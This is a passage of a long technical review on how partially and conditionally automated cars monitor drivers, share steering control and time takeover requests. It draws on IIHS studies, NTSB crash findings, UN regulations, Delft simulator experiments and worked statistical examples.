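|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before the alarms started, but they did not become more attentive. Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time around first-stage reminders that they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Time spent on things unrelated to driving and time spent looking away from both the road and the screen each rose by nine points.

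Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned to respond faster, and the first-stage reminders did become about 0.4 seconds shorter. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first and last weeks. They then took their hands off again about 1.1 seconds sooner in the last week than in the first.

Twelve of the 14 drivers were men, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers examined only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side, so their data don't show how attentive these drivers were over a whole trip. Darkness or sunglasses hid the driver's eyes in about a third of the first-stage reminders and in 11 of the lockouts. The drivers were getting used to both a new car and automation, and a month may be too short to show their settled habits. Neither study measured crashes.

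### From hands on the wheel to lockout

Most Level 2 cars use some version of the following sequence to keep the driver involved.

| Step | What the car does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check the hands | Senses touch or turning force on the wheel | Hands do not show where the driver is looking |
| Check the gaze | Follows the head or eyes with a camera | Eyes do not show what the driver expects to do |
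| Remind | Displays a message | Draws the driver's eyes to the screen |
| Escalate | Adds sound or vibration | Comes late if the first reminder lasts long |
| Slow down | Reduces speed to a crawl or a stop, usually in lane | Leaves a slow or stationary car in traffic |
| Lock out | Refuses to switch the automation back on for a time | Drivers may not understand why |

Many of the hands-on-wheel reminders in the Tesla study were false. The car had a camera facing the driver, but at the time Autopilot relied on a sensor that measured turning force, so it could miss a hand resting on the wheel. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before 52% of the first-stage reminders and before eight of the nine lockouts in which the video showed their hands. Some of those drivers may have thought that holding the wheel was all they had to do.

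A camera can track the driver's head, eyes or both. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft test protocol from Europe's car-safety rating programme, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head away from the road, from "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move. A monitor that tracks only the head will miss lizard movements.

A visual reminder can draw a driver's eyes away from the road. In the Tesla study, drivers spent 77% of their time looking towards the road before a first-stage reminder and only 56% during it, because they looked at the screen to read the message. Sound and vibration reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, but carmakers often start with a gentler alert to avoid annoying people or startling them into a swerve. In the 72 sequences that escalated, the silent first stage lasted 13 seconds on average, long enough for a car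 at 70 mph to travel about 410 metres. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, a briefing from the European Transport Safety Council, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving which found that glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

Slowing the car reduces the force of any collision and gets the attention of drivers who ignore alarms. Some cars also call for help, because a car stopped in a live lane is an obstacle to traffic behind it.

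A lockout is the only step with a lasting consequence for the driver, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Yet three of the four drivers Autopilot locked out tried to switch it on again, in two cases within two seconds. Mueller and colleagues suspect that these drivers had not seen or understood the message.

### Where to set the threshold

A carmaker has to decide how much apparent inattention should trigger a warning. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver is inattentive in 5% of the ten-second stretches in an hour, or 18 out of 360. A strict monitor catches 90% of these but also warns in 5% of the attentive stretches. It gives about 16 correct warnings and 17 false ones, so the driver soon learns to give warnings little weight. A lenient monitor catches 60% and warns wrongly in 1% of attentive stretches. It gives about 11 correct warnings and three false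 ones, but misses about seven stretches of inattention.

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the carmaker needs better evidence about the driver, which it could get, for example, by combining hand and gaze measurements and adding up glances over several minutes. Two groups have also proposed adjusting the reminders, though neither has tested its proposal. Mueller and colleagues suggest counting the reminders a driver triggers on a trip and warning repeat offenders sooner. Suryana and colleagues would make reminders stricter on highways, where drivers relax, and less frequent in towns, where the traffic keeps them alert.

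Drivers also adapt to whatever the car measures. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded from both month-long studies that if a car treats a small movement of the wheel as proof of attention, people will learn to make that movement. The same could happen with a camera that treats the direction of the face as proof.

### What a camera missed in San Antonio and Philadelphia

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads while a camera watches them.

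In San Antonio, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both their drivers. Neither Ford driver braked or steered. The Fords' emergency braking did not activate either, and the NTSB thinks both situations were probably beyond what the system could handle. In each case, the driver ahead of the Ford had just steered around the obstacle, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers.

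The San Antonio driver was looking repeatedly at the car's central screen. Ford's monitor assessed each glance separately, so it did not detect a long series of glances away from the road with little attention to the road between them. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol or drugs and had probably been using her phone, which the monitor could not reliably distinguish from looking at the road. The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation in both cases and asked for US performance standards for driver monitoring. It also recommended changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding and improve drivers' attention. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Ford promised to take the recommendations seriously and that the US road safety regulator has three pending investigations into BlueCruise.

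The two crashes show that a driver can meet the monitor's requirements right up to a fatal collision. They can't be used to estimate how often the camera works, because nobody investigates the trips on which a warning made a driver look up.

Other evidence on cameras is more encouraging but mostly indirect. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 American owners of Subarus with a camera that can watch the driver even when no automation is on. About 87% said they kept it on for most or all of their drives. So people will tolerate at least this camera, but the figure does not show that it made them more attentive.

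IIHS has also rated the safeguards on partial automation. Its engineers check, among other things, whether a car detects that the driver is looking down, that the camera is covered, or that the driver's hands are occupied when they should be ready to take the wheel. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, no system performed well in every category, but at least one did well in each. A carmaker could therefore build a much better system from existing parts, in some cases with only a software update.

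### What Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024 and covers what its drafters call driver control assistance systems, which are Level 2. The driver remains responsible throughout. A car that complies must

- check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both;
- give distinct warnings if the driver seems disengaged;
- bring itself to a complete stop if the driver does not respond;
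- give the driver enough information to supervise it.

Carmakers also have to provide accurate educational material and avoid marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading. UNECE concedes that nobody can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the material.

The regulation's drafters warn of overtrust, because the better a system is, the more its drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. Yet they also accept that a system may not manage to follow every country's traffic rules. The regulation depends most on the driver's attention where the system fails to do so, because the drafters count on the driver to stay involved and compensate.

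Its definition of disengagement has a similar weakness, because it refers to "the system's determination" that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan, decide and intervene safely. Under a literal reading, a driver is not disengaged if the camera system wrongly classifies them as attentive. An approval authority should therefore ask how often the monitor's classifications match those of people watching the same video.

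The rules are starting to allow more hands-off driving while requiring closer checks that the driver is watching the road. In 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted draft amendments and sent them for a vote in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the amendments would let the car overtake without the driver's confirmation while it checks that the driver is looking ahead. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but not elsewhere. ETSC thinks the change puts the marketing of new features first. Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring but warned that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

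European law also requires monitoring in cars when no automation is switched on. Basic distraction warnings became compulsory for new models in July 2024 and for all new vehicles in July 2026, according to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, by the British transport research company TRL. The United States has no comparable standard, so cars sold there may have a sensor in the wheel, a camera or both, with very different criteria for attention.

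### How Tesla owners describe their own control

Suryana and colleagues used interviews to assess whether Level 2 cars are under meaningful human control in everyday use. A team at Delft had interviewed 103 people with access to Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, for an average of 78 minutes each. The researchers excluded four interviews in German and scored the other 99 against tracking and tracing.

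To assess tracking, they looked for every mention of four safety features and checked whether the feature behaved as Tesla's documentation describes and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. Blind-spot monitoring and lane-departure avoidance met both criteria in more than 80% of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings did worse. Some drivers credited them with preventing a crash, but others described needless braking or a failure to react to debris on the road.

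To assess tracing, the researchers checked whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to intervene and accepted responsibility. In the answers they coded, 39 people described keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 described keeping one. Their alertness depended on the system, according to 26 people, and 28 said the same about their readiness to act. They generally watched FSD Beta closely, because they expected it to make mistakes, and relaxed with Autopilot. But several said automation made them more observant, because they could look further ahead and check their mirrors more often.

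Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies the conditions for meaningful human control. Their most useful finding is that drivers knew and accepted that they were responsible, but were least prepared to act when they trusted the car most.

The decision to assess the driver for tracing is questionable. The researchers chose the driver because Tesla's terms make the driver responsible, so they tested whether customers comply with the company's contract. Someone at Tesla could also meet the tracing condition, but the researchers didn't interview the company's engineers or managers. The scoring also mixes knowledge with behaviour, although a driver who ignores the rule about keeping hands on the wheel has a different problem from one who has never heard of it.

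Drivers can also feel safe when tracking fails, so their sense of safety can't substitute for it. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, reports 54 occasions on which people felt safe, including 13 on which the car had not done what the driver wanted. Some drivers felt safe even when the car braked too suddenly or too late, because they were confident that they could take over. The 2025 study found no case in which a safety feature malfunctioned and the driver still felt positive about it, but it covered different functions and compared them with Tesla's specifications.

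In the interviews, drivers described their own behaviour, and there were no recordings from the car to check their accounts against. The participants came from online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had selected the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so ordinary owners may well be less careful. Participants may also have given the answers they thought respectable. The counts are of participants who raised a subject, so 39 out of 99 is not the share of Tesla drivers who hold the wheel with both hands. The interviewers never asked about meaningful human control, so the link between the answers and that concept is based only on the researchers' judgement.

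*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation by Suryana (2026), reports driving-simulator experiments. The simulator data could capture some aspects of tracking, but Suryana found that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. A record of a driver's hand positions and glances does not show whether the driver understood the car or felt responsible for it.

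### Can monitoring make supervision work?

Pessimists think people cannot supervise continuously. Drivers supervise less well as the automation improves, and monitoring systems can track only their bodies. Suryana defends the proposition that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they constantly perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews fit this, since people watched FSD Beta because it worried them. If the proposition is right, a carmaker would have to keep its customers slightly afraid of the product, even though it has strong commercial reasons to reassure them.

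Optimists reply that most existing systems are poor tests of what monitoring can do. The Tesla drivers learned the car's rules within about a week, so drivers could learn better habits from a car with better rules. Lockouts and escalated warnings became rarer even with a crude sensor. Design changes such as shared steering may also help. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel.

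Both sides can be right about different drivers. Suppose drivers watch the road 70% of the time and, when watching, respond in time to 80% of failures. They will then catch 56% of all failures. If excellent monitoring raises the time spent watching to 95%, they will catch 76%, which is a large gain. But even perfect monitoring of the eyes could not raise the figure above 80%, because drivers who are watching still fail to respond in time to the other 20%. Better automation can also cancel the gain. A system that fails half as often is no safer if its drivers catch 52% of failures instead of 76%.

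These numbers are invented because nobody has good real ones. The month-long studies measured hands, glances and distraction, and none of the evidence on cameras shows that monitoring reduces crashes in Level 2 cars. The case for relying on good monitoring is much weaker than the case for requiring it, which is still strong because monitoring is cheap and the drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia were the only remaining protection for the people in front of them.

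A carmaker could find out how far to rely on it with a fairly simple experiment:

1. let ordinary customers use the system for at least a month, so that they have time to relax;
2. bring them to a test track and stage a failure they do not expect, such as a soft dummy car that the automation ignores;
3. count how many of those whom the monitor rated as attentive brake or steer in time.

If many of them do not, more warnings will not help. The carmaker should then design the car as though nobody were watching, or limit the system to roads and speeds at which it can prevent the crash by braking on its own.

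## Designing the controls through which a driver intervenes

A driver who sees a problem in time still has to make the car do something else. The car's software infers what the driver wants from how they use the steering wheel, pedals and buttons, but different carmakers' systems interpret the same input differently. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, studied four Level 2 systems, which at the time worked as follows.

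| What the driver does | Ford BlueCruise and Nissan ProPILOT Assist | GM Super Cruise | Tesla Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers gently within the lane | Lane centring stays on | Lane centring stops, but can resume once the driver has re-centred the car | Lane centring stops until the driver switches it back on |
| Presses the accelerator | Automation pauses until the driver releases the pedal | Same | Same |
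| Presses the brake | Automation switches off until the driver reactivates it | Same | Same |

These choices affect which of the driver's reasons the car can respond to. Suppose a driver overtaking a lorry wants half a metre more room. In the Ford or the Nissan, she steers to the far side of the lane and the automation continues to help. In the Tesla, she has to give up lane centring, then switch it on again. If this happens several times an hour, she may well stop bothering.

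### Trading control and sharing it

In traded control, the driver and the automation steer at different times. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the wheel at the same time, and the wheel's position still determines where the car goes. "Cooperative steering" is a looser term for lane centring that stays on while the driver steers within the lane.

A simple traded controller works like this:

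1. The automation steers while the driver's turning force on the wheel stays below a threshold.
2. When the force exceeds the threshold, the automation stops steering and the driver has full control.
3. When the force has stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually takes over again, unless the driver intervenes.

The Delft experiment described below used these rules with a threshold of 0.2 newton-metres. That is roughly the torque from hanging a 100-gram weight on the side of an ordinary steering wheel. A driver can therefore take over with one finger, but can also do so accidentally by resting a hand on one side of the wheel.

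The rule for returning control can also be dangerous. If a driver steers away from a motorcyclist and then relaxes, the automation takes back control after about a second. A car passing at a relative speed of 10 km/h is alongside the motorcyclist for more than two seconds, so the automation could begin steering back too soon. A safer rule would also require the automation's intended path to be close to the one the driver has just chosen.

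Haptic shared control needs no switch. In its simplest form, the automation acts like a spring attached to the wheel:

automation's turning force = stiffness × (angle it is aiming for − actual angle)

Suppose the automation's target angle is 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, to the left of where the driver is holding the wheel. A stiffness of 2 newton-metres per radian produces a gentle pull of 0.4 newton-metres. A stiffness of 30 produces 6 newton-metres, which is like holding up a three-kilogram weight at the rim.

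Automation can act on the steering wheel like a spring that the driver can push against. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, call the strength of this connection the level of haptic authority. They want designers to keep the force below the maximum a person can exert, so that the driver can always overrule it. A weak spring is easy to overrule but provides little help. The spring pulls the wheel back as soon as the driver relaxes, which is convenient after a small adjustment but dangerous if the automation still hasn't detected the hazard the driver is steering away from.

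Drivers also have less to overrule if the automation aims for a path they would choose. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018) tested this with 16 drivers in a simulator in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts*. Their older controller guided the car along the centre of the road. The new one followed the path of an average driver and helped with the steering through a bend even when the car was exactly on that path. The new controller reduced the occurrence of opposing forces by a factor of 2.3 and the drivers' effort by a factor of 3.2, but drivers did not rate it as significantly more useful or satisfying than the older controller or unaided driving.

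### Twenty-four drivers and an undetected motorcyclist

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared traded and haptic shared control in a driving simulator at Delft. The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the university's student and research community. They wore virtual-reality headsets and steered along a two-way rural road, repeatedly overtaking slower vehicles with oncoming traffic in the opposite lane. Their speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and they had no control over the pedals.

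After one manual run, each participant completed four runs with each kind of control, in random order. Each run lasted about 100 seconds. In every automated run, the car silently failed to detect one motorcyclist and steered towards a collision, which the driver had to prevent. The researchers had warned participants that the system was unfinished and that they would need to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

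After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the properties of meaningful human control proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: whether drivers had enough control, felt the car understood them, understood the car, felt they were working together with it, and felt responsible. The other two were about safety and trust.

| Measure | Haptic shared control compared with traded control |
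|---|---|
| Reaction to the silent failure | Faster, by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Greatest force the driver used | Lower, by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Number of takeovers | Higher, by 1.37 standard deviations |
| Opposing forces, steering reversals, smoothness, deviation from the automation's path | No detectable difference |
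| Ratings for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust | Higher |
| Ratings for feeling understood and feeling responsible | No clear difference |

These results favour haptic shared control, but less strongly than they appear to. Under traded control, the researchers timed reactions up to the moment when the driver gained authority over the steering, but under shared control they timed them up to the moment when the driver and the automation began pushing in opposite directions. They also counted takeovers differently in the two modes. Time to collision is comparable between the modes, but the difference in it was small and would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the eight behavioural comparisons. The comparison of ratings was exploratory.

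The researchers had predicted 15 links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings, and confirmed one. Drivers felt less understood the more they and the automation pushed against each other, and this result holds after correcting for 15 tests. But the car was following a recorded path and did not infer what the driver wanted. A carmaker could therefore make drivers feel understood by reducing the resistance in the wheel, without making the car track their reasons any better.

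Drivers felt more in control when they reacted later, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may give people a stronger sense of acting than an early, small one. A company that chose its controls by asking customers how much control they felt could therefore choose a design that makes them react more slowly.

Drivers' comments help explain the ratings. They liked having continuous access to the steering and being able to overrule the car easily. Gentle forces helped them understand what the car intended, but strong ones made them feel that the car was taking control away. Several found it hard to readjust after an abrupt takeover, and one felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early.

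Both modes could also weaken drivers' sense of responsibility. One driver felt less responsible under traded control when physically disengaged from the wheel, and another did under shared control when the wheel forced them into a manoeuvre. Distrust made drivers feel more responsible.

The researchers treat their findings as preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation. Their participants were few, young and drawn from academia. The controllers were deliberately simple. The traded controller gave no audible warnings or takeover requests, and the shared controller did not adapt its path to the driver. Participants also knew that failures were likely and drove for only about 14 minutes in the main runs. The study therefore tested how people correct a car when they are alert, and can't show how they would correct it after months of uneventful commuting.

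### When to share and when to trade

Abbink and de Winter took opposite sides in a debate published as *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). Abbink argues that control should be shared as long as drivers are responsible for correcting the automation. He cites a 2008 simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while all those with traded control ran off it.

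De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that keeping a person involved also preserves human error. He draws on a simulator experiment in which the automation steered around a pedestrian in an emergency. If it worked in 99% of emergencies and steered into oncoming traffic in the rest, he calculates that 1,000 emergencies would lead to

- 10 collisions with the automation in full control;
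- 55 with shared control and strong guidance;
- 228 with shared control and weak guidance.

This is a good argument for automatic emergency manoeuvres but a weak one for traded control in ordinary Level 2 driving, because the calculation applies when the automation has detected the hazard and planned an escape. In the same experiment, when the automation failed to respond, traded control led to more collisions than shared control. That situation is much closer to what happened with the undetected motorcyclist.

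As a compromise, Petermeijer proposes trading control in simple environments where the car can bring itself to safety, and sharing it where the system's limits are hard to define. This suggests shared control for most Level 2 steering and traded control for Level 3. But this is still a hypothesis, and drivers may offset some of the safety gained from shared control by driving faster. In one simulator study, they drove at 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without it. They might also keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

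Designers can also use shared control as a transition from automated to manual driving. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested this with 32 drivers in a simulator. Shared control improved safety overall, but when another vehicle braked suddenly, the differences between drivers grew, mainly because some found sharing control mentally demanding. This kind of transition may therefore be a poor choice for an emergency, even if it helps the average driver.

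### What owners say about cooperative steering

Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 regular users of the Ford, Nissan, GM and Tesla systems. Each user watched videos of a car of their own make, first on a clear motorway, then passing a pickup and trailer that stayed close to the lane line, and finally passing a pickup and trailer that had been weaving.

Owners of the cooperative Ford and Nissan systems were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, and 48% less likely beside the weaving one. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 9% to 61% and 22% to 67%. The groups did not differ significantly on the clear road. Few people in either group said they would keep both hands off. Beside the weaving pickup, about 5% of owners with cooperative systems and 10% of the others said they would.

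Whether a car allows hands-free driving does not fully explain the difference. Ford and GM both allowed it on some roads, but 7% of Ford owners and 11% of GM owners would have kept their hands off the wheel beside the weaving pickup. Nissan and Tesla both required hands on the wheel, and the figures were 3% for Nissan owners and 9% for Tesla owners.

In IIHS's summary of the survey, Mueller suggests that drivers avoid steering because it is a nuisance to keep reactivating the system. But most owners of each of the four makes thought their system stayed on when they steered, and the Tesla and GM owners who thought so were wrong. Those owners can hardly be deliberately avoiding reactivation if they don't know that steering turns the system off, although experience may still have shaped their habits. People who like to steer may also prefer to buy cars whose systems stay on when they do.

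A survey can show what owners believe and what they say they would do, but not what they would do beside a real trailer or whether the steering design caused the difference. A carmaker could test this by randomly giving cooperative steering to half the cars of one model and recording how drivers in both groups steer.

### Mode confusion and accidental deactivation

A driver who wrongly believes that lane centring is still on is experiencing mode confusion, a mismatch between the person's idea of what the machine is doing and its actual state. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists four design flaws that can cause it in aviation. All four have equivalents in cars:

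- the driver misinterprets a symbol or sound;
- the mode changes without a command, as when lane centring resumes by itself;
- the system behaves the same way in most modes but differently in one;
- the car gives no adequate signal that the mode has changed.

A driver who switches off the automated steering by accident has little time to notice. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of room on each side. If the driver knocks the wheel at 70 mph, switching off the steering and leaving the car pointing one degree off course, the car will reach the lane line in about 1.6 seconds. Requiring more force on the wheel to switch off the steering would prevent some accidental deactivations, but it would also make deliberate interventions harder. A better solution is to keep the required force low, reduce the automation's own force on the wheel gradually, and sound a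 distinct tone whenever it stops steering.

Mode confusion can also occur when a driver thinks the automation is off and the wheel starts to turn. Some people defend switching the automation off completely as a way to prevent this. Shared control is not a complete solution either. De Winter points out that its forces may be too weak to feel when the driver and the automation agree.

Pedals need the same care. InsideEVs reports a crash in which a 75-year-old driver pressed the accelerator while using Autopilot, putting it into override. The Tesla hit a minivan and then a pickup at about 110 mph, killing the driver and his wife. A carmaker cannot just block overrides that seem unwise, because UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, lets the driver override the system at any time, according to the legal research site Lexploria. The car can at least make clear that pressing the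 accelerator has overridden its speed control.

### What the display should reveal

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display show the current mode, how the system works and what its goals are in that mode, and what will make the mode change. The mode should always be visible, and the driver should be clearly notified of every change. In a Level 2 car, "steering and speed on" is more useful than a brand name, and "steering off, speed on" is essential when the system has stopped steering but still controls speed.

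The display also has to show what the car is planned to do next. A force on the wheel conveys only the automation's steering input at that moment, so a driver who feels a pull to the left cannot tell whether the car is starting to overtake or making a small correction. A line showing the planned path for the next few seconds and a short signal before a lane change can make this clear.

The car's confidence is harder to display. Software can estimate it, but the estimate may be at its maximum even when the car has failed to detect a motorcyclist, and a confidence bar would then reassure the driver just when they need to act. Showing which road users the car has detected is safer, because a driver who sees a motorcyclist on the road but not on the display has a reason to intervene. The display should be simple enough to check at a glance.

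If a carmaker displays the driving system's confidence, each level should correspond to a measured failure rate and come with an instruction for the driver. For example, "Lane markings unclear: steer now" is much more useful than "72% confident".

### Testing an intervention interface

George and colleagues recommend starting with a situation in which the driver and the automation want different things, then choosing measures that match the relevant properties of meaningful control. A carmaker could turn this into the following test:

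1. Write down what every steering, pedal and button input does, including the thresholds and how the automation resumes.
2. Choose a few conflicts, such as giving a motorcyclist more room, and set the pass marks in advance.
3. Recruit drivers who vary in age, strength and experience, and let them use the system until it feels routine.
4. Stage a silent failure in one run without saying which, on a closed track with a soft target or in a simulator.
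5. In other runs, include an accidental knock of the wheel and a moment when the automation resumes by itself.
6. Measure the time to the driver's first deliberate input, the force used, the closest approach and what happens after the automation resumes, using the same definitions for every design.
7. Pause some runs and ask which functions are on, what the car will do next and how to stop it. Ask how much control the driver felt only after that.
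8. Repeat the test whenever a threshold, a display or the automation's preferred path changes.

An outside assessor should ask for the written control logic from the first step. During its Autopilot investigation, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla and other makers of Level 2 systems for engineering details about control authority.

Testing the silent failure takes many participants, because each person can be properly surprised only once. If all 24 drivers in a test avoid the motorcyclist, the carmaker can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 12% of similar drivers would hit the rider. To bring that limit below 1%, it would have to test about 300 drivers without a collision.

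## Giving a driver enough time to take over

A driver in a Level 2 car should already be watching the road when something goes wrong. In conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may be watching a film, where the law allows it, so the car has to ask them to take over, and the carmaker has to decide how far in advance. That decision depends on two durations. The takeover time runs from the request, or from a critical event, to the driver's first deliberate control input. The time budget runs from the request to the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation.

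### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h on a motorway and detects roadworks ahead that it cannot handle. The handover goes roughly as follows, although the steps overlap:

1. The system recognises that it is about to reach a limit of its operational design domain.
2. It issues a takeover request and keeps driving.
3. The driver looks up from the film.
4. The driver puts down whatever they are holding and moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
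5. The driver works out why the car is asking, where the other vehicles are and what to do.
6. The driver makes the first deliberate steering or braking input, which ends the takeover time.
7. The driver settles into steady driving at a suitable speed and position.

Getting back into position to drive can take longer than noticing and understanding the request to take over, especially if the driver's arms have far to move, according to an experiment cited in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019).

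Some researchers measure takeover time only up to step 4, when a hand touches the wheel. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles on takeovers, reject this measure because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready changes little from one situation to another. This movement seems to be mostly a reflex. The time to the first deliberate input does depend on the situation. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Drivers may well grab the wheel just as quickly in both cases but need longer to find a gap in dense traffic.

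Researchers commonly count an input as deliberate if the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. A startled driver can do either without understanding the situation. Zhang and colleagues point to several studies in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

An assessor has to measure the quality of the takeover as well as its speed. Liang and colleagues found 38 measures of takeover outcomes in the literature, including sideways acceleration, workload and the shortest time to collision, but no agreed standard. Any single measure can mislead. For example, a driver who brakes violently for an obstacle may keep a comfortable time to collision with it but leave the driver behind very little time to react.

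### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so those drivers may not have needed that long to take over.

They also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

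| Change | Effect on mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 seconds | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 seconds | Six or more |
| Having eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 seconds | Six or more |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds | Five or fewer |
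| Receiving a request instead of having to notice the problem | −0.58 seconds | Six or more |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second | Six or more |
| A request by sound or vibration instead of a visual one | −1.41 seconds | Five or fewer |

Drivers who are given more time to take over use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they act, which is what a carmaker should want. A short average takeover time in a study may only mean that the researchers put drivers in frightening situations. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a short takeover time as a goal in itself, and recommend sensors with a longer range.

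The studies showed no consistent effect of age on takeover time, although several compared drivers in their twenties with drivers of about 70. Older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when there is no hurry. In a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, however, among drivers who had been reading, older ones took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over and younger ones 3.61.

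### Planning for slow drivers

A time budget equal to the average takeover time would be too short for many drivers. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a carmaker needs to know how long the slowest few per cent take.

As an illustration, assume that individual takeover times have a mean of 2.7 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds and a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of those logarithms are

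σ = √ln(1 + (1.4 / 2.7)²) = 0.488

μ = ln 2.7 − σ² / 2 = 0.874

The time by which 99% of drivers have responded is then

exp(μ + 2.326σ) = 7.5 seconds

| | Takeover time | Distance travelled at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.7 seconds | 90 metres |
| 95% of drivers have responded | 5.3 seconds | 178 metres |
| 99% have responded | 7.5 seconds | 250 metres |
| 99.9% have responded | 10.8 seconds | 360 metres |

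A time budget of 2.7 seconds would end before about 40% of these drivers had done anything.

The shape of the distribution and its standard deviation are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but it describes the spread of their 520 averages, not of individual drivers. The experiments that Liang and colleagues list have standard deviations between 0.80 and 1.84 seconds, so the assumed 1.4 seconds is plausible.

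The estimated share of very slow drivers depends heavily on the assumed distribution of takeover times. About one driver in 600 would take longer than ten seconds under a lognormal distribution, but fewer than one in ten million would under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. A carmaker that wants to make claims about these rare cases therefore has to measure them.

Published average takeover times also leave out participants who never reacted, which makes drivers look faster than they are. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot show how much time is safe to allow for a takeover, because crashes may depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

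### Adding a buffer

After the first deliberate input, the driver still has to slow down or change lanes. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation and add a margin:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer also covers errors in the prediction. The car could base its prediction on the traffic, the position of the driver's hands and where the driver is looking. The statistical model of Zhang and colleagues gives an idea of the result. It estimates 2.15 seconds for an urgent, audible request to a driver looking at a fixed screen with no other vehicles around. A handheld device multiplies this by about 1.26 and nearby traffic by about 1.20, so a driver holding a phone in traffic would need

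2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 seconds

This is still an average for people in that situation. Some of them will take much longer.

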